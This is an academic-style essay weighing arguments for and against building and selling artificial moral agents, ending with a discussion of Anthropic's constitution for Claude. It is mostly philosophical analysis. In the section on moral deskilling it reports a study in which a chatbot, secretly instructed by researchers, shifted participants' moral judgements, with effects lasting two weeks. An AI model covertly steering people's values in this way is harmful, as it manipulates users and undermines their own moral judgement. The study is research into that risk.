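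The claim that machines could judge better than people does not depend on moral realism. Someone who thinks that morality rests on human attitudes or agreements can still hold that one decision is better than another. Rosas points out that few people would dismiss human rights as a fiction just because philosophers have not established absolute moral truths. If van Wynsberghe and Robbins' objection were sound, no one who rejects moral realism could say that a fair judge decides better than a corrupt one.

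Formosa and Ryan's argument avoids moral realism, but it still needs a moral standard, and the one they supply concerns only how the car decides. A car could weigh the considerations explicitly but badly, for instance by giving more weight to richer people. To show that the car would act better, Formosa and Ryan also need a standard for what it does, and people disagree about whether the passenger or the child should die.

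The Andersons say that machines should not act autonomously in a domain where there is no consensus on the right behaviour. This makes it easier to say what counts as better judgement, but it also rules out many of the hard cases in which better judgement would be most valuable. Schuster and Kilov describe another way to justify a contested decision. People who think an election result is wrong can still accept it because the procedure was fair, and they might accept a machine's decisions on similar grounds. However, Schuster and Kilov argue that the leading methods of aligning AI with human values do not yet provide such grounds.

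Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object that moral judgement may require emotion, in which case a machine without emotions could not judge well. The Andersons reply that emotions often lead people to behave unethically, and that a robot needs to recognise other people's feelings but not to have any of its own. Formosa and Ryan suggest that programmers can reproduce what an emotion does, and cite Arkin's work on an equivalent of guilt. Another mechanism might replace compassion if compassion matters because it draws attention to suffering, but not if moral judgement partly consists in feeling something, as some philosophers believe. Even then, the machine might reach the same decisions, which may matter more to a patient who needs help than how it reached them.

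Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) studied how people rate machine judgement in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4, a model from 2023, answer them in his style. In a pilot study, 187 participants who did not know which advice was which rated Appiah's and GPT-4's advice about equally useful. When they had to choose, they preferred the AI's advice 57% of the time. A panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but the panel was too small for the result to be statistically significant.

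In the main study, which had 642 participants, people who had not yet seen any advice wanted it from an AI in only 27.4% of cases. Those who read both pieces of advice preferred the AI's in 46.8% of cases when the sources were labelled and 53.7% when they were not. The rise from 27.4% may be partly due to a change in the question, because the first group was asked whom they would rather ask and the others were asked which advice was more useful. The effect of the labels is clearer, since people were less likely to prefer the same advice when they knew it came from an AI.

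The results are good evidence that a machine can produce moral advice that people, including some experts, find as useful as a leading ethicist's. But usefulness ratings do not show that the advice was right, and good prose may have raised them. The ratings also concern advice on a reader's letter, not decisions that a machine carries out by itself.

### Moral deskilling

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that even if machines made better moral judgements than people, this would not be a clear reason to use them. Aristotle held that people need to practise moral judgement to live well, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned that handing moral decisions to machines could cause moral deskilling, the loss of people's moral skills.

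Formosa and Ryan take the worry seriously, particularly in care work, where people exercise important moral skills. But they think it would be perverse to refuse better decision-makers so that humans can keep making worse choices. People could still practise moral skills through their relationships, literature and video games, and decisions such as how to vote. Machines could also advise people and leave the decision to them. The Andersons go further and hope that ethical robots would be good role models.

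Two other replies in Poulsen and colleagues rely on analogies. Poulsen recalls Socrates' fear that writing would make people forgetful, which he says nobody has shown to be true. Neely says she does not hand all her arithmetic to a calculator, and expects people to keep some moral decisions for themselves too. The calculator comparison is awkward, because many people who use one probably do get worse at mental arithmetic. They don't mind because they value the answer more than the skill. Aristotle, by contrast, thought that exercising moral judgement was part of a good life. People who have lost the skill of moral judgement would also be less able to notice when a machine goes wrong.

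There is little direct evidence for or against moral deskilling. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that the literature on it consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews. Experiments on advice test a related premise, that people will let machines shape their moral judgements. People readily followed ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem, which supports the premise, as does a more recent study of conversations with chatbots.

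In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as promoting an incompetent relative. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to change the participants' ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating on a nine-point scale fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings did not change significantly after conversations with a neutral chatbot, though participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing.

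The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so some of the change could have been the usual drift of extreme answers towards the average. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out. Their result shows that the chatbot persuaded people, but it doesn't show deskilling, because someone who changes her mind after an argument may be exercising her moral skills. Neither experiment measured whether people became worse at judging for themselves.

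### Understanding morality

One reason given for building AMAs is that the attempt might teach us about morality even if the machines proved useless. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that programming an ethical theory reveals little about human morality, because people do not reason by ethical theories. Research in moral psychology suggests that emotion, evolutionary history and irrelevant features of a situation all influence moral judgement. A machine would have to combine these influences to emulate human morality.

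This is a fair objection to anyone who expects a utilitarian program to explain how people think. But in the passage van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote, Gips hoped to learn about the assumptions "built into the ethical theories themselves" and about how to behave more ethically. A program could help with both even if people don't reason the way it does. Formosa and Ryan add that trying to build AMAs helps test whether morality can be reduced to an algorithm, which many philosophers doubt.

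Their main example is MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for advising doctors. As Schuster and Kilov explain, the program learns from a medical ethicist's judgments. She considers a case, such as a patient who refuses treatment, and scores how strongly each possible response satisfies or violates each of four duties: to respect autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. She also says which response is right overall. The program then uses inductive logic programming, an early form of machine learning that searches for logical rules to fit examples, to find a rule that accounts for all her verdicts.

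The Andersons reported the resulting principle in their 2007 article. Under it, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and if accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good. For example, the health worker would accept an informed refusal of a life-saving drug on religious grounds, but would challenge a refusal made out of panic. The Andersons say that nobody had stated the principle explicitly before. Medical ethicists already knew that these duties could conflict, and the principle specified when one should give way to another.

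The rule MedEthEx produced is a real but modest result. It summarises the judgements of the ethicist who trained the program, and Schuster and Kilov point out that MedEthEx cannot learn from two trainers who disagree. The program can therefore reveal what is implicit in an expert's judgements, but not whether the expert is right. Formosa and Ryan accept that people might have made similar progress without trying to build AMAs, but argue that this does not make the attempt useless.

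In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield describes how he built a simple ethical robot, gave it a balanced dilemma, and became persuaded that it is a fallacy that robots can resolve dilemmas better than humans. His work shows that researchers can learn from AMAs even when the machines perform badly. But they can do so in a laboratory, so the argument from understanding gives no reason to put a moral machine on a hospital ward.

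## If the reasons fail, should the sale of moral machines stop?

At the end of their paper, van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask machine ethicists for better reasons, and ask policy makers and academics for a moratorium on "the commercialization of robots claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". The moratorium would let academic study continue while protecting consumers, people who encounter the robots indirectly, and society at large.

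Van Wynsberghe and Robbins word the demand differently in different places. In the abstract, they say that the development of commercially available AMAs should stop until machine ethicists supply good reasons for building them. In the conclusion, the moratorium has no stated end and covers robots "claiming" to reason ethically. Just before that, they advise engineers not to give robots ethical reasoning at all, because it adds no critical function. These versions cover different machines. If a company sold a robot that reasoned ethically but advertised it only as safe, it would break the rule in the abstract but not the one in the conclusion, and the reverse would be true if it falsely advertised a robot as reasoning ethically.

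### From weak reasons to a ban

In outline, the argument for the moratorium is short:

1. Machine ethicists have given no good reason for building AMAs.
2. So companies should not sell AMAs until someone gives one.

Even if the reasons for building moral machines fail, it doesn't follow that their sale should stop. That conclusion needs a further premise about who has to justify what, such as that a company may sell a product only after somebody has shown good reason to make it. Hardly anyone believes this about products in general. Shops can sell novelty toys, for example, simply because people want them.

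A narrower and more plausible premise is that a company must justify a product in advance if the product could do serious harm. Regulators treat medicines this way. But on this premise the moratorium depends on evidence of harm, which is the least developed part of the paper. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention several dangers, including deception, lost freedom and moral deskilling, but mostly to rebut arguments for AMAs, not to show that the dangers are grave enough to justify a ban. Their criticism of the reasons still matters. If AMAs have no benefits, even a moderate risk could justify keeping them off the market, though someone would have to show that the risk exists.

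Ryan Tonkens made a similar demand for justification when he suggested that the billions needed to develop AMAs might do more good in health care or education. Formosa and Ryan reply that nobody expects researchers to show that every line of research is better than all other uses of the money. Sison and Redín, by contrast, say that people have no duty to build whatever they can, and may decide to stop now to avoid problems they cannot solve later. Their argument gives an engineer a good reason to choose other work, but a law that stops other people from building AMAs needs more support.

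### Chomanski's case for allowing sale

Chomanski's 2020 commentary is about this step from criticism to prohibition. He argues that a ban is not the only remedy if buyers are likely to be misled. For instance, a regulator could fine a company that advertised its robot as caring about its owner. Chomanski accepts that people might neglect other good things in life for a one-sided relationship with a machine, or suffer when the illusion breaks. But he points out that some people probably also stake their happiness on naive advice from self-help books.

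He also uses the breathalyser example against Van Wynsberghe and Robbins. An ignition lock has no moral reasoning, yet it can trap a woman fleeing a violent partner. If that dilemma does not justify banning ignition locks, it is hard to see why it would justify banning AMAs.

On moral deskilling, Chomanski expects that the machines people regard as superior moral reasoners will be those that make their reasoning explicit. People would then have to examine that reasoning for themselves, much as they argue with philosophy professors in the comments under popular articles. The experiments with ChatGPT's moral advice are less encouraging, since participants followed it about as readily without reasons as with them. But they do not show that a ban is the right response, and Chomanski notes that Shannon Vallor, who raised the worry, does not explicitly call for one.

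His more general objections concern liberty. He calls the aim of protecting users "decidedly paternalistic", because a ban would stop even well-informed adults from buying a machine they wanted. He doesn't dismiss concern for willing users, but thinks it needs extra justification. He also cites John Rawls's view that everyone needs free choice of occupation to pursue their own idea of a good life. Some manufacturers might knowingly misrepresent their machines, but he denies that this would justify outlawing the whole trade.

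The charge of paternalism applies to only part of the moratorium. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also want to protect indirect users and society, and a pedestrian has not agreed to share the road with a car someone else bought. Similarly, freedom of occupation does not entitle anyone to a trade that injures other people. Chomanski's case for allowing sale is only presumptive, so evidence of serious harm to others could defeat it. But he does move the burden of proof back to those who want the moratorium.

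He also reports a reviewer's point that armies could get AMAs largely outside the market. A moratorium limited to commerce might therefore not cover the battlefield, one of the morally salient contexts that van Wynsberghe and Robbins discuss.

### Disagreement, responsibility and slavery

Evidence of harm might come from the existing objections to AMAs. Formosa and Ryan answer nine of them, including the objection that people will never agree on which ethics to program. They reply that people already agree on a good deal, for example that killing for fun is wrong, and broadly agree on the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics. They add that people still have to act when they disagree, and that machines will have to as well. Formosa and Ryan treat the choice of who should set a machine's ethics (its users, its manufacturer or a regulator) as a question about how to build AMAs,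 not whether to.

That distinction is less helpful once a company wants to sell the machine. If nobody has decided who should choose the settings, the manufacturer chooses them by default, and thousands of buyers may get the same ones. Sison and Redín complain that cars and robotic nurses would make moral decisions before their designers had settled on an ethics. This is a better argument for delaying sales than the argument that the reasons for AMAs fail, although a regulator could end the delay by setting rules.

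Another objection concerns the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine causes harm and no person is fully responsible, because the machine made the decision and neither its maker nor its owner controlled it at the time. Formosa and Ryan propose to close the gap by law, and cite a scheme in which all users of self-driving cars would pay a tax or insurance premium to cover the risks. They admit this may leave a "retribution gap", since a bereaved family may want to see a particular person punished, not just receive a payment. They also compare AMAs to dogs, since an owner can be responsible for what a dog does without fully controlling it.

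Sison and Redín doubt that the gap exists, because a machine can do nothing outside its algorithm. If someone ignores the instructions, sits in the back of a self-driving car on a busy motorway and crashes, that person is responsible for the crash even though they did not want it. If a careful user crashes, the designers may be at fault. Sison and Redín also warn that collective insurance would encourage carelessness. In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons see it as an advantage that their machines cannot be held morally responsible, because they want the blame to fall on the people who design and build the machines.

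In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and found that responsibility was the most discussed topic. They cite evidence that people who think an AI caused harm intentionally often blame the AI itself as well as its developers and the company. They warn that AMAs could become "scapegoats", and say that the EU's AI Act and American policy proposals often lack clear guidance on who is liable for an AMA's decisions.

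This is a good reason to improve liability law, but it only weakly supports the moratorium. The gap comes from a machine's autonomy, not its moral reasoning. A driverless car that reasons only about distances and speeds raises the same question of who should pay when it hits someone. Moral reasoning may also tempt people to blame the machine, because it seems to have known that what it did was wrong.

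Formosa and Ryan also address the objection that people want robots as servants, but keeping a moral agent as a slave would be wrong. They reply that a simple AMA, such as a car with a crash rule, has no important moral status, so people may use it as they like. Servitude might not wrong a general-purpose AMA without consciousness, but treating a humanlike one badly could encourage people to treat one another badly. A conscious AMA would deserve rights like those of humans. They say this is a reason not to mistreat it, but not a reason against creating it, just as the wrongness of enslaving children is not a reason against having them.

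Formosa and Ryan go further and suggest that a conscious machine might be better off existing in an unjust world than not existing. This is a dangerous argument, because it would also excuse having children in order to enslave them, provided their lives were worth living. But their defence of simpler machines doesn't depend on this argument.

Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reported in October that Anthropic's usage policy would bar "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models from 12 November. The rule exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. It does not answer the objection about slavery, which is about putting a moral agent to work at all, even if people treat it well.

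### What the moratorium would leave alone

Some of the replies defend activities that the moratorium would permit. Formosa and Ryan point out that a single AMA in a laboratory does not threaten anyone's moral skills, and the eight contributors to the 2019 reply jointly defend only research. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can agree with all of this.

The moratorium conflicts with proposals to use AMAs in cars and in care. Adam Poulsen and the Andersons appeal to the shortage of carers, a reason van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not examine. The Andersons imagine a robot that helps an old person stay at home when no trained human is available. Poulsen argues that good care has to fit the patient's values, and that a robot that could not work out that an old woman needs company would fail her. He reports that in his study of 102 participants, a care robot that adapted to each user's values proved acceptable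 and usable.

This is the kind of better reason that van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked for, but it is incomplete. A shortage of carers is a reason to build care robots, but it is a reason to build AMAs only if the robots need ethical reasoning to do the job well. A robot could learn from a questionnaire, without ethical reasoning, that its owner likes company. Poulsen's case is strongest where a patient's values conflict from one hour to the next and nobody is there to ask.

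### Can a machine act at all?

Sison and Redín reject AMAs for a more fundamental reason. Like Aristotle, they hold that moral agents are beings that act voluntarily. An action is voluntary if it originates in the agent's own will and the agent knows what she is doing. They argue that a machine has no desires and selects only the means to a goal that people wrote into its algorithm. They add that only living human beings have will and understanding, so better software could not supply them.

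Sison and Redín also use Aristotle's distinction between making (*poiesis*) and acting (*praxis*). Making aims at a separate product, such as a chair, which people can judge without knowing how the carpenter felt. Acting matters for its own sake and for how it shapes the agent. Someone who gives money to the poor for publicity can give the same amount as a generous person but does not become generous. Sison and Redín place machines on the side of making, so a machine can be a good instrument but cannot be good in the way a person is.

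The claim about goals is weaker than it looks. On Sison and Redín's own account, flourishing is the final end of every human life, and nobody chooses it. Aristotle also held that people deliberate about means, not ends. Sison and Redín can reply that humans freely choose many lesser purposes and understand why they matter. But then the important difference is understanding and will, not who set the final goal. Their evidence that machines must lack these is largely their theory of life, which relies on a soul they concede is "empirically unverifiable".

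Fabio Fossa's account of AMAs avoids this dispute. In the 2019 reply, he describes them as autonomous tools that carry out their functions within moral constraints and "satisfy our moral expectations". He explicitly denies that this makes them agents in the way humans are. Sison and Redín could accept nearly all of this, since a care robot that respects a patient's refusal of food may just be a better-made tool than one that does not. Ben Byford, another contributor, goes further and says that if a machine and a person reach the same outcome, it makes little difference whether the machine understands morality. Sison and Redín would object that motive matters. It does when people judge character, but the patient's immediate concern is that the robot stops.

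Sison and Redín give a reason not to call machines "moral agents", but not a reason to forbid their sale. If no machine can be a moral agent, a ban on selling artificial moral agents would either apply to no product or only stop sellers from using a misleading name, which advertising rules could do instead. Sison and Redín do not claim that using such machines is intrinsically wrong. They think practical wisdom should decide most cases, so they welcome Formosa and Ryan's attention to context.

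### Language models

Alan Winfield called the moratorium premature because the commercial development of explicit ethical agents "has not started at all". That was a reasonable description of robotics in 2019, but companies now sell language models trained to follow written ethical guidance. OpenAI publishes its guidance as the Model Spec. Anthropic's guidance uses more openly ethical language. Mor, Abend and colleagues report in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026, written primarily for Claude itself. The document explains the reasons for the values Anthropic wants the model to follow.

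Anthropic uses its constitution to train Claude, not just as a reference for the model to consult. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it in training to produce synthetic examples and to rank responses. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the text the "final authority" on its vision for the model, but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match.

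Whether Claude is an AMA depends on whether it meets each part of van Wynsberghe and Robbins' definition. It is not a robot in the ordinary sense, but neither is Corti, the emergency-call program they discuss. It clearly meets the requirement to go beyond safety and security, since Anthropic wants it to be honest and care about the world.

The condition about real-time human input is harder to apply to a conversation, because the person supplies input constantly. When someone asks Claude for advice on a dilemma and then decides for herself, Claude resembles Corti. When Claude refuses a request, or carries out a long task without anyone approving each step, it settles the moral question without a human. The same model can therefore have a moral role in one use and not in another.

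The most disputed requirement is moral reasoning. Formosa and Ryan included conversational software among possible AMAs, and said that a neural network trained on ethical data could be an explicit ethical agent if it adapted to new situations. Claude can state moral considerations and apply them to cases nobody wrote down in advance. But a model might produce an acceptable answer from trained habit and then cite a principle that played no part in it. We can't tell from the constitution whether Claude's stated principles produce its answers, because the document describes what Anthropic intends, not how the trained model works. Sison and Redín would deny that Claude reasons morally in either case. But Claude is at least a serious candidate for an AMA under van Wynsberghe and Robbins' less demanding definition, and Winfield's objection that there is nothing yet to ban no longer holds.

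Anthropic's stated reasons closely resemble those that van Wynsberghe and Robbins rejected. A spokesperson made the argument from complexity to Fortune (2026), saying that models must "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to use good judgement in new situations. Anthropic also says in the January text of its constitution that most foreseeable cases of unsafe or insufficiently beneficial AI result from harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of wisdom. This is a version of the argument from harm, though more modest than Matthias Scheutz's claim that moral competence is the only way to minimise harm.

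Anthropic uses fixed rules as well as judgement. It acknowledges that clear rules have benefits, including transparency, and Azar reports that the constitution contains absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reasonably say that the company uses fixed rules where the danger is greatest. But their main reply to the argument from complexity was to restrict a machine's surroundings, and much of a general-purpose model's commercial value comes from not being restricted in this way. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, which would make sense if the need for broad moral guidance grows with a model's range of uses.

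Anthropic's reasons therefore support giving moral guidance to a model that people can use for almost anything, but they do not show that companies should sell such a model. Robbins' principle of envelopment implies that companies should not sell one.

No government appears to have adopted the moratorium. Scholars are instead asking how existing law applies. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, tests Moor's four categories against the EU's AI Act and liability rules. As an alternative to a moratorium, Winfield proposed in 2019 that if AMAs became practical, the public should be consulted before they were used, and they should then be subject to stricter oversight and more transparency than ordinary robots. Publishing a constitution provides some of that transparency, but it does not replace public consultation or outside supervision.

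Applied literally to language models, the moratorium could also make them more dangerous, because a company could comply by removing the ethical training and selling a model with the same knowledge and skills. Alejandro Rosas had warned that a machine able to learn about any subject would be more dangerous without moral rules. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would presumably want to keep that model off the market too, for safety reasons. But then they would be objecting to selling general-purpose models at all, and a moratorium on ethical reasoning would target the wrong feature.
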